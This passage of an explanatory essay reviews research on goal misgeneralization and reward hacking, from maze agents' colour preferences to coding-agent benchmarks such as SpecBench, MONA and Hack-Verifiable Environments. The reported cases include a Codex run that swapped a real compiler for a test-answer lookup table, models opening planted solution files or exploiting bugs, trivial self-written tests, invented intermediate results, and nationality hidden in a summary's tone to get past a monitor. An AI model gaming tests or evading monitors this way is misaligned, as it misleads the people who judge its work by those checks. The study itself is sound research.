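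Most agents trained on a yellow line again preferred a yellow gem to a red line, although several had no preference. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it to the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, since only the gem was yellow.

The way computers store colour probably explains this. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red channel or the green one. A green line looks the same as a yellow line in the green channel, but in the red channel the yellow gem stands out and the green line doesn't. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents using the green channel chose the green line, while those using the red channel chose the gem.

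Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by training another 100 agents on black backgrounds, because the original textures had uneven amounts of each colour. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the lines explained 56 percent of the variation between agents in choosing between the yellow gem and the red line, which was less than the researchers had expected.

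One result contradicted their explanation. A pure red line on a black background is visible in only one channel, so agents trained on it should have had no choice of channel. Yet when these agents faced a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, which the researchers could not explain.

Rare preferences also appeared. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An agent from another group had trained on a red line but competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green one.

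These results rule out one version of the simplicity hypothesis, in which the description lengths of the environment and the goals determine what an agent learns. All 100 agents in each group had the same maze generator, reward, algorithm and type of network, so any measure based on those things gives them the same score. The seeds changed which mazes each agent trained on, but all the mazes came from the same generator.

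The hypothesis can still hold if description length is measured in a language whose basic words refer to colour channels. "Find high red" and "find high green" are equally short in that language, so the hypothesis would predict an even split between them, which is roughly what happened on black backgrounds. But it took hundreds of trained agents to discover that the basic words should refer to channels rather than to colours as people see them.

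### Can simplicity identify a person's goals?

Some researchers hope a program can infer the intended reward from human behaviour, so that nobody has to write it down. People make mistakes, so the program must work out both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a preference for simple explanations can't separate the two.

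They model a person as a *planner* $p$ and a reward $R$. The planner turns the reward into a policy, $p(R) = \pi$, and contains all the person's skills and biases. Suppose somebody always steps right in a corridor whose coin is always in cell 9. Many pairs explain this equally well:

| Planner | Reward | Why the person steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Wants the coin | It leads to the coin |
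| Ignores the reward | Wants nothing | The planner is just the rule "go right" |
| Takes whatever pays most immediately | Wants to step right | Each step to the right pays |
| Does the opposite of what is rational | Wants to avoid the coin | It is the worst way to avoid the coin |

Watching the person for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the ambiguity remains. Their argument that simplicity doesn't help either has four steps:

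1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can combine them to get the policy. So no pair that explains the policy can be much shorter than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair with a few extra instructions. The second and third rows of the table are examples: one puts the whole policy in the planner, and the other puts it in the reward.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be.
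4. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the true pair adds only two minus signs. So a pair with exactly the opposite reward is about as short as the true one.

The proof assumes a "reasonable" language, in which these small changes take few bits. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that some languages would make the true pair shortest, for example by giving it a one-character name. They also show similar results for complexity measures that include running time, although some of the degenerate pairs need an extra assumption.

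They then conjecture that the true pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. A full account of human irrationality would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and nobody has found a simple way to separate wants from mistakes.

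This conjecture is easier to challenge than the proof. Human biases affect behaviour, so any complete description of the behaviour must include them. If people act by planning to get what they want, the true pair could be the shortest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would contain the true pair plus a few extra instructions.

But the true pair also has to specify which behaviours are mistakes. A list of purchases doesn't show whether someone paid more for chocolate because it tastes better or because of an irrelevant number, and only the second is a bias. If that distinction can't be derived simply from the behaviour, it adds to the length. Even if the true pair were the shortest, it might be only a few bits shorter than the reversed pair. Under the $2^{-K}$ rule, a ten-bit difference would give odds of about a thousand to one, but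 a change of description language could easily reverse them.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics, where simplicity seems to work well. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and one could build degenerate pairs there too, such as a law that lists everything that happens. One difference is that physicists mostly want predictions, and every pair that fits the whole history predicts it equally well. An AI trying to help somebody has to act on the reward alone, and acting on the reversed reward would be disastrous.

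This argument concerns explanations of existing behaviour, so it doesn't show which goals trained agents acquire. But it does complicate the question, because simplicity alone may not decide whether a CoinRun agent is seeking the right-hand end or just following the rule "move right". Langosco and colleagues' test for telling agents from mechanical devices also depends on starting assumptions about how likely each goal and each device is.

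### Long values and short pointers

Armstrong and Mindermann cite several authors who argue that human values are complex, including Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2011. If human values have no short description, a learner that prefers goals with short descriptions will tend to learn something else that fits its training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full description of what people value takes a million bits, while "get high ratings from people" takes a thousand. The $2^{-K}$ rule then gives the ratings goal $2^{999{,}000}$ times the initial weight of the intended goal. The learner has no realistic chance of learning the intended goal unless training includes enough cases where the two goals conflict.

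This calculation assumes that the learner starts with no knowledge. *Conditional complexity*, written $K(x \mid y)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ given $y$. As *Algorithmic information theory* explains, extra information shortens descriptions. The text of *War and Peace* is long, but a computer that stores a million books needs only a 20-bit catalogue number to find it. Similarly, a language model trained on a lot of text about what people want may already represent human values in some form. If so, training would only need to point to those values to make them the model's goal.

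Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes an optimistic scenario along these lines. People label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases. An algorithm learns from these labels what the categories mean, and can then learn much more from psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. In the pessimistic scenario, the human mind doesn't divide neatly into these categories, so a few labels are not enough. The algorithm learns categories that match the examples but go wrong elsewhere, and what people want may not be among them. A more intelligent algorithm wouldn't fix this, because the categories are badly defined.

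Even in the optimistic scenario, a short pointer to human values doesn't guarantee that the model will learn them as its goal. A model that represents human values probably also represents what earns high ratings, and the pointer to that could be just as short. Prior knowledge would then remove the intended goal's huge disadvantage but leave the two goals roughly tied in description length. The maze agents show that when two cues fit the training data equally well, which one an agent learns to follow can depend on the random seed.

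### Measuring simplicity for one learner

Simplicity may still predict something if researchers measure it for a particular learner. Romano and colleagues asked people to produce random sequences of zeros and ones, then looked for patterns in them using a small programming language with operations such as printing and repeating. When they fitted the language to a person's earlier sequences, it predicted that person's later ones better than an average version did.

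The best predictions about maze agents also came from the agents' own earlier choices, in both Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments and Brown and Young's. No description of the maze could have given these predictions, which supports the part of the conditional claim about the learner.

Researchers could test the simplicity hypothesis directly by training the same type of network on each goal separately, using levels where only that goal earns reward, and counting the steps it takes to learn each one. Before training on levels where either goal earns reward, they could then predict that the network will usually learn the faster one. This would fix the measure of simplicity in advance and make the hypothesis falsifiable. It would predict how often the network learns each goal across many training runs, but not which goal it learns in a single run with a new seed.

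## Do longer tasks produce more specification gaming?

Description length is hard to measure, but anyone can count steps, hours or lines of code. Task length also matters in practice because coding agents now build whole programs that nobody reads in full, and their developers judge the result by running tests. If agents game tests more on longer tasks, test results will be least reliable for the work that is hardest to check by hand.

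### Three meanings of horizon

Researchers use "horizon" for at least three quantities, and a finding about one needn't hold for the others.

*Episode length*, the $T$ in the worst-case bound on learning, is the number of steps before an episode ends. It is ten in the corridor.

The *optimisation horizon* is the number of steps of future reward that training counts when it evaluates an action. It is a setting of the training method, not a property of the environment. If the designer sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero, corridor episodes still last ten steps, but training credits each action only with its immediate reward. The agent then learns to step onto the coin from cell 8 but gets no reward signal for walking towards it from cell 5. The optimisation horizon also differs from the effective horizon, which measures how much lookahead an agent needs to find the best action.

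*Task size* is the amount of work a task involves, measured in lines of code or hours of human labour. It is only loosely related to the number of steps an agent takes. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 20 software tasks for *SWE-Marathon* and estimated that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents had two to ten hours per task. An average attempt used 27 million tokens, the short chunks of text that language models read and write, and the longest used 877 million.

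Earlier sections gave some evidence on the first two meanings. Longer episodes reduced goal misgeneralization in Shah and colleagues' apple-collecting game. In Karwowski and colleagues' random environments, the discount factor correlated only weakly (0.07) with the fall in intended reward. Neither result suggests that a longer horizon is dangerous in itself. The evidence that length matters comes mainly from coding agents, where "longer" usually means a bigger task.

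### Thirty programs, two sets of tests

*SpecBench* measures the effect of task size most directly. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a program from a written specification and some starter code. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

Every task has two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check that a query can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test might use a single query that does all three. The specification already requires such combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both sets, and the reference solutions do. The benchmark reports the difference between the two pass rates:

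$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

The visible tests are the proxy reward, and the hidden tests stand in for the intended one. *SpecBench* calls $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap".

Across roughly 2,000 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models, agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of task size. The largest gap between visible and hidden test pass rates was 21 percentage points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

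These are single worst cases. The 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, is a steadier measure. It grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The kernel is about 73 times as long as the JSON parser, so the fitted line rises by about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. The average gap also grew with size.

### What code size leaves unexplained

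The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.21, which means that code size accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the gap. For an ordinary straight-line fit, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.46. The exact share is hard to interpret, because $R^2$ normally describes a line through the average, while *SpecBench* reports it next to a slope for the 90th percentile. There is clearly a trend, but predictions of the gap in a particular run based on it would often be badly wrong.

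Some of the remaining variation is between runs on the same task, which the length of the reference solution can't explain. When agents wrote a C compiler under one search method, the gaps ranged from 0 to 99 points, with a median of 55.

Other differences between tasks could explain part of the trend. Most importantly, the larger programs had no more visible tests than the smaller ones.

| Size of reference solution | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
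|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

A visible test therefore has to cover almost nine times as much code in the largest programs as in the smallest. The JSON parser has 45 visible tests and the kernel has 36. So the proxy gets worse as the task grows, and the experiment can't tell us whether the longer task or the worse proxy widens the gap. *SpecBench* suggests that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests for single features. If so, the trend supports the conditional claim, that length matters through its effect on the quality of the proxy. An experimenter could check this by giving larger programs proportionally more tests.

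The programming language also changes with program size. Seven of the nine smallest programs are in Python, while all the largest are in C or Go. C programs can fail in ways that Python programs usually don't, for instance by mismanaging memory, and such errors may appear only when features interact. The roughly 2,000 runs also cover only 30 tasks, so they provide much less evidence about the effect of size than 2,000 independent observations would.

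### Weaker models and longer searches

Models that scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had larger gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. They passed almost as many visible tests as stronger models but far fewer hidden ones. Even the strongest models had some gap.

*SpecBench* also varied how agents searched. With every method, agents repeatedly revised their programs after seeing the visible test results. The *Linear* method improves a single program step by step, *Autoresearch* does the same but keeps the best version so far, and *AIDE* explores several branches and returns to the most promising one. No method was consistently safer. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE, but OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest gap with AIDE.

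The gap didn't reliably shrink as agents had more time to fix their programs. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the 90th percentile often increased in later steps. This is probably because each revision responds to a visible test, so an agent can keep adding fixes for single features without repairing the design they share.

An earlier version of the study found a clearer trend on 43 tasks that asked agents to speed up small pieces of GPU code. The proxy was the speed of the code on its own, and the real goal was faster training of a whole neural network. The share of tasks where the proxy improved but the real goal did not rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100 steps.

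The tasks were the same size throughout, so the effect comes from more optimisation, not bigger tasks. But the result may overstate how much gaming grows. A task can't count as hacked until the agent has improved the proxy, and fewer agents will have done that after ten steps than later. Some genuine improvements may also make no measurable difference to training because the improved code takes up little of the total time.

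### Is the gap gaming or inability?

The most serious objection to *SpecBench* is that its gap may measure capability failures. Nearly every program passed almost all the visible tests, so $s_{\text{visible}}$ is close to 1 and

$$\Delta \approx 1 - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

The gap is then the failure rate on the hidden tests. An honest agent that can write individual features but can't make 30,000 lines of code work together would produce a large gap, and the gap would grow with the size of the program. It would also be larger for weaker models, which is what was observed. An agent that fails completely has no gap, and some of the C compilers with a gap of 0 didn't work at all.

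Deliberate exploits were rare in the sample of programs that *SpecBench* examined. Much more often, the agent had written features that worked alone but shared no information. One database program had separate code for joining tables and for grouping rows. It passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had added. *SpecBench* acknowledges that these failures are not deliberate reward hacking, but they count towards the gap between visible and hidden test scores in the same way.

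An experiment that adds visible tests of combined features helps separate the two explanations. The added tests should close the gap if the agent can write a well-integrated program but has no incentive to, and should make little difference if it can't. The experiment resembles Chen and colleagues' test of whether a model is capable of a task.

In the database task, the gap between visible and hidden test scores fell from 35 points to 9 once the agent could see tests of combined features, so much of the original gap came from visible tests that didn't cover those combinations. The task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 points, so the improvement is about three tests. In the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the agent was unable to do the work rather than gaming the tests. A larger gap on longer tasks therefore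 doesn't show that gaming is more common on them.

One run is hard to explain as inability. Codex was writing a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. It wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, so it could do part of the task honestly. Later in the run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This version passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE's selection rule chose it over the genuine compiler because it had the higher visible score.

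Another C compiler suggests that a long program needn't have a large gap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under continuous human supervision, and at 186,000 lines it is longer than any reference solution in the benchmark. Its developers tested it on a standard collection of more than 900 C programs. Its gap on the benchmark's tests was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for the agents that worked alone. In almost all its failures, it accepted a program that it should have rejected, such as one that defined the same variable twice. The standard collection contains only valid programs, so no test during development had checked whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

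The comparison favors the supervised compiler, because about half of the hidden tests come from the collection its developers had used. But the compiler's remaining errors match a specific omission in the proxy, and the program's length doesn't explain them.

### Do long tasks produce consistent errors?

If agents increasingly pursued a wrong goal as tasks got longer, we might expect them to make the same mistakes each time. Hägele and colleagues tested this by splitting error into bias and variance. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and called the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*.

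Suppose a coding task has two tests. A model that always passes the first and never passes the second fails half the tests, and all of its error is bias. If it instead passes each test in half of its runs, its average score is the same but it is less consistent, and half of its error is variance.

Longer runs were more incoherent on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. To check whether harder questions caused both the longer reasoning and the inconsistency, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning or more actions than the median were still substantially less coherent than those with less, although average scores were similar.

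This doesn't prove that length causes incoherence. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, most became slightly more coherent. Perhaps losing track of a problem makes a model both reason for longer and answer less predictably. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced variance, as expected in theory, but an agent can't average over its attempts once it has deleted a file or sent an email.

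In a more controlled experiment, small neural networks of up to 5 million parameters were trained to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

This is evidence against steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but it is much weaker evidence about specification gaming. Hägele and colleagues believe the rewards in their tasks had no meaningful flaw, and they expect that with a flawed reward, bias from the flaw would come to dominate as models improved.

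Their measure could also miss gaming. On coding tasks, error means failing the tests, so an agent that passed them by cheating would have no error. An agent that tried to cheat in one run out of five and failed would mostly add to variance, so behaviour measured as incoherent can include occasional gaming.

### More length or more opportunity?

A hack rate counts the runs in which a model cheats at least once, and a longer run has more chances to include a cheat. Suppose an agent has a 1.5 percent chance of cheating on each task, whatever happened before. If it does $k$ tasks in a row, the chance that it cheats at least once is

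$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^k.$$

If an agent has an independent 1.5 percent chance of cheating on each task, the chance that it cheats at least once is 7 percent over five tasks, 10 percent over seven and 53 percent over 50. This increases the risk for someone who relies on the whole run, but it doesn't mean that a longer run makes the agent more inclined to cheat on any particular task.

Thaman studied length by joining up to seven tasks into a chain, in which later tasks use the results of earlier ones. In one chain, an agent finds the suspicious period in a log file, extracts the records from that period, and matches them to other data. Models cheated more in longer chains. The rate jumped at a length of five, where agents could no longer check their own work, whereas a constant chance of cheating on each task would have produced a smooth rise. The results in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* don't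 fit a constant chance either, because models often played several games before finding a hack and then almost always repeated it.

Models cheated at different rates on chains with the same number of tasks. In chains of five, they cheated 8.1 percent of the time on realistic multi-step jobs but 2.3 percent on simple ones, such as checking dates and counting functions. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so these rates are rough.

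Chains also create a type of exploit that single tasks don't have. The most common cheat was to invent an intermediate result and skip the work that should have produced it. The grader recalculates these results, so it can reject an invented one even if its format is correct. Length can therefore add exploits as well as chances to use them, and better checking can remove these exploits without shortening the task.

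Access to exploits affected cheating more than any reported change in task length did. Thaman found that closing off exploits while keeping the tasks the same reduced cheating by 88 percent, or 5.7 percentage points, which implies a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent.

Desai and colleagues took similar precautions with much bigger tasks. Before accepting a task, they had an AI agent search for ways to pass without doing the work, and they revised any task where it succeeded. They then ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each of the 20 tasks. They used a language model to help review all 1,300 runs for signs of cheating.

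Agents attempted an exploit in 13.8 percent of the runs, but none of the exploits they submitted earned reward. The agents had a strong incentive to look for shortcuts, since even the best combination succeeded in fewer than 30 percent of its attempts.

The attempt rate is about twice the 6.5 percent in Thaman's benchmark, where agents had 15 minutes per task. But the two studies used different models and defined cheating differently. Desai and colleagues counted an attempt even if the agent only probed the checking program or read a solution file. We therefore can't conclude from this comparison that longer tasks double the rate. Still, the results show that agents can fail to exploit even tasks that take weeks of human work, provided that somebody has looked for the exploits first.

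### How far ahead training looks

The best evidence that horizon can cause gaming comes from work on the optimisation horizon. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor in an early step so that it can collect an undeserved reward in a later one.

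Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the early step because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit. At each step, the agent is trained to maximise only

$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing by preparing an exploit that the overseer doesn't recognise as useful.

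The clearest test is Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four gridworld in most of the experiments. An agent can push two boxes into a hole and gets one point for each, minus 0.01 for every step, but the designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. The agent can still get both boxes in if it first pushes one in front of the camera to block its view.

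Suppose the honest solution takes 6 steps and the exploit takes 20 (both numbers are invented). The honest agent earns 0.94 and the cheating agent earns 1.80, so training that counts reward over the whole episode favours cheating. Training that counts reward only six steps ahead doesn't include the reward for the second box.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon from 1 to 50 steps in 50-step episodes. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. The states, actions, episode length, proxy reward and approval stayed the same, so the optimisation horizon must have caused the change.

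Short horizons work only if the approval is good enough. With random noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, though at moderate noise levels some horizons still allowed the task without allowing the exploit. The approval also came from a policy that was optimal for the intended reward, which is a generous assumption because designers usually can't write that reward down.

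MONA's short horizon removed the agent's incentive to cheat, and didn't just make the exploit harder to discover. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by using MONA to train an agent that already cheated every time. The agent unlearned the exploit and switched to the intended behaviour.

Two experiments with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash show that multi-step gaming can occur in episodes of only two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests but no extra reward for thorough ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote a test using a list that was already in order, repeated that test ten times, and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The version trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate,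 high-quality tests.

In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Ordinary training produced a model that conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than any model could without using nationality, while the MONA-trained model stayed at about that limit.

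The episode had only two steps. The outcome depended on whether the reward for the decision could influence how the model learned to write the summary.

MONA has limits that also bear on how much the horizon explains:

- It doesn't prevent exploits that take one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.
- Hacking came back when the approval depended on outcomes. In the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as approval. The model again learned to signal nationality, although its optimisation horizon was still one step.
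- A shorter horizon isn't guaranteed to be safer, since an agent may stumble into the first step of an exploit for other reasons.

Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained this way would have struggled to find AlphaGo's Move 37, because human overseers wouldn't have seen the move's value in advance. AlphaGo trained on the results of whole games, but its long optimisation horizon did no harm because the reward was exact. Farquhar and colleagues built all three of their environments to contain a multi-step exploit, so their results support the conditional claim that a longer optimisation horizon leads to more gaming when the proxy has a flaw that takes several steps to exploit.

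The discount factor may have mattered so little in Karwowski and colleagues' experiment because nothing ensured that the flaws in their random rewards would take several steps to exploit.

In two variations on Camera Dropbox, the risk of cheating depended on the length of the exploit relative to the optimisation horizon, and the size of the environment made little difference. The first variation enlarged the grid, which made both the honest solution and the exploit take longer, but the overall pattern stayed much the same. The second used four partly transparent boxes, so that blocking the camera required one, two or three of them. The more boxes the exploit needed, the longer the optimisation horizon could be before the agent started to cheat.

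## Why do systems cheat more when the task is harder?

Long tasks are usually hard, so it is difficult to tell whether length or difficulty makes systems cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hack rates rose with difficulty for most models and games. These results help separate the two explanations because one of the games became harder by getting shorter.

### Harder games with the same shortcuts

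The experiment used the 15-puzzle, Wordle and Tower of Hanoi. In Wordle, the player guesses a secret five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters were right. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Each model could also use a simulated file system, where the experimenters had planted a file with the solution and a copy of the game's source code with a deliberate bug. A program recorded a hack whenever the model opened the solution file or used the bug. Earlier experiments mostly relied on people or other models to spot cheating. In a 2025 chess study by Bondarenko and colleagues, for example, models had access to the game's full codebase and a language model judged what they did. Thaman notes that reasoning models such as o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 gamed the specification in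 that study. But the study used a single fixed game, so it couldn't measure how cheating changes with difficulty.

Five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5-Codex) each played every game at five levels of difficulty, ten times per level. That makes 750 runs in total, but each hack rate is based on only ten. If a model's true hack rate is 50 percent, the rate measured over ten runs will typically be off by about 16 points. The evidence therefore rests on the repeated upward trend rather than on any single rate.

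A second experiment kept Wordle the same and varied how hard the shortcut was to find. The six levels ranged from giving the solution file's location in the instructions to encrypting the file and placing it among many decoys. Each model played 30 games at each level, and the hack rate fell steadily as the file became harder to find. Qwen and Kimi always opened the file when the instructions gave its location, and never otherwise. Results at that level are hard to interpret, since a model might reasonably take the instructions as permission. But the other three models' rates also kept falling across the levels where the instructions didn't mention the file.

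### What the harder games have in common

The difficulty settings change the formal measures of search in different directions.

| Game | Easiest to hardest setting | Length | Choices per move | Size of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | 6 guesses to 2 | Falls from 6 guesses to 2 | Unchanged | Falls |
| Tower of Hanoi | 3 disks to 7 | Shortest solution rises from 7 moves to 127 | 2 or 3 | Rises from 27 positions to 2,187 |
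| 15-puzzle | 5 random shuffling moves to 50 | Shortest solution rises from at most 5 moves to at most 50 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Cutting Wordle from six guesses to two makes it harder but shortens the horizon and shrinks the search tree. If the game allowed 2,000 words, the number of possible guess sequences would fall from about $6 \times 10^{19}$ to 4 million. Adding disks to Tower of Hanoi also makes it harder, but it lengthens the horizon, because the shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Hacking increased in both games as they got harder, so neither a longer horizon nor a larger tree can be the common cause.

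Description length doesn't explain why systems cheat more on harder tasks either. One short procedure solves Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, and the rules of two-guess Wordle differ from those of six-guess Wordle by a single number.

In all three games, though, the harder settings make an honest win less likely. With two guesses, a Wordle player gets feedback only once before the final guess. If a model playing Tower of Hanoi chooses the right move 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will solve the three-disk version 93 percent of the time and the seven-disk version 28 percent.

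### Weighing the shortcut against honest work

A simple model can combine the two experiments. Let a win be worth 1. Honest play wins with probability $p$ and costs $k$ in effort. The shortcut works with probability $q$ and costs $c$, which includes the effort of finding it, the risk of a penalty and any reluctance that the system acquired in training. The system cheats if

$$q - c > p - k.$$

For simplicity, suppose the shortcut always works and honest effort is free, so the system cheats whenever $c$ is less than $1 - p$. The value of $c$ varies between games because the system notices the shortcut faster in some than in others. Using invented numbers, suppose $c$ is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 for a shortcut that is easy to find, and between 0.6 and 1.6 for a well-hidden one.

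| Wordle guesses | Hanoi disks | Chance of an honest win | Hack rate, easy shortcut | Hack rate, hidden shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 5 | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 7 | 5% | 85% | 35% |

As in the experiments, the hack rate rises down each column and is lower for the hidden shortcut than for the easy one. Wordle and Tower of Hanoi have the same rates, even though Wordle gets shorter as it gets harder and Tower of Hanoi gets longer, because length affects the hack rate only by changing the chance of an honest win.

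Models sometimes reason roughly this way. In one Wordle game, Gemini searched the files after noting that "a direct deduction seems unlikely with only one guess remaining".

But training could also make a system cheat more on harder tasks without the system comparing anything. Suppose 5 percent of its attempts in training use a shortcut and earn reward, and another 50 percent succeed honestly. Training then reinforces honest work ten times as often as the shortcut. On a harder task, where the shortcut rate is the same but only 1 percent of attempts succeed honestly, training reinforces the shortcut five times as often as honest work.

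Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, directly tested the effect of training. They asked models for a rule that explains which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The program that checked the answers only tested whether each train got the right direction, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again, because a real rule would still work after the renaming and a list of names would not.

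Together, the models produced 40 such lists at the ten lower levels of complexity and 458 at the ten higher ones. Each model gave one answer per task, so the increase can't come from longer episodes. The models that used the shortcut belonged to the GPT-5 and Olmo 3 families, whose training included reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which weren't trained this way, never used the shortcut.

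Helff and colleagues then trained one copy of a model with the flawed checker and another with the renaming test. Only the first developed a growing gap between its scores on the two checks.

One of their results is hard to explain with the simple model. GPT-5-mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium setting and 84 at the highest. More reasoning should reduce cheating by making honest success more likely, but it can also make a shortcut easier to find. We therefore can't use the simple model to predict whether cheating will rise or fall without measuring both effects.

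A case from Minecraft comes closer to changing only the chance of honest success. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI researchers first trained to imitate videos of human players and then rewarded for obtaining items. A glitch could put an item in the agent's inventory without the agent making it, and the reward still counted it. The agent learned to use the glitch, so it never had a real crafting table for making better tools.

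Another agent started from a version of the same model with extra training on the first few minutes of human games, when players make basic items. It didn't use the glitch, although the game and the reward were the same. The researchers suspect that it was already better at making these items properly. An agent that can make a real table also loses more by using the glitch, because a real table leads to more valuable rewards later.

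### More chances, mistakes and pressure

Thaman tested 13 models on standard and harder versions of the benchmark's tasks. The harder versions made the honest work more difficult with more data, misleading files and tighter limits, but kept the same shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls (commands or programs that the model runs) on the harder versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones. Every model used an exploit in a larger share of its runs on the harder versions.

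Thaman concludes that models take shortcuts when honest solutions become complex enough by comparison. But longer runs also give models more chances to cheat, as longer chains of tasks did. If the chance of cheating on each tool call stayed the same, a rate of $r$ on standard tasks would become $1 - (1-r)^{23/12}$ on harder ones. The last column of the table shows this prediction for seven of the models.

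| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks | Prediction from extra calls alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |

For all seven models that cheated in more than 1 percent of standard runs, the prediction is within three percentage points of the actual rate, so more opportunity could explain their entire increase. Cheating rose more than predicted in the six models with lower rates, which fits the idea that their training holds back cheating until honest work gets hard enough. But rates this low are imprecise. DeepSeek-V3's true rate on standard tasks, for example, could be as high as 2.6 percent, which would predict 4.9 percent on the harder ones.

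More opportunity to cheat is a poor explanation for the Wordle results, because the harder game has fewer turns. It is still possible, since searching the files doesn't use up a turn and so the number of turns doesn't limit how long a model can search.

The planted bug in Tower of Hanoi lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. A model that loses track of seven disks could do this by mistake, and the program would still record a hack. Some of the increase could therefore be capability failure, as in *SpecBench*. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* acknowledges that weaker models may trigger a bug by accident, and that a model may open a file out of curiosity. But some of the hacking was clearly deliberate. In one game, o3 noted that it could "cheat by making direct moves".

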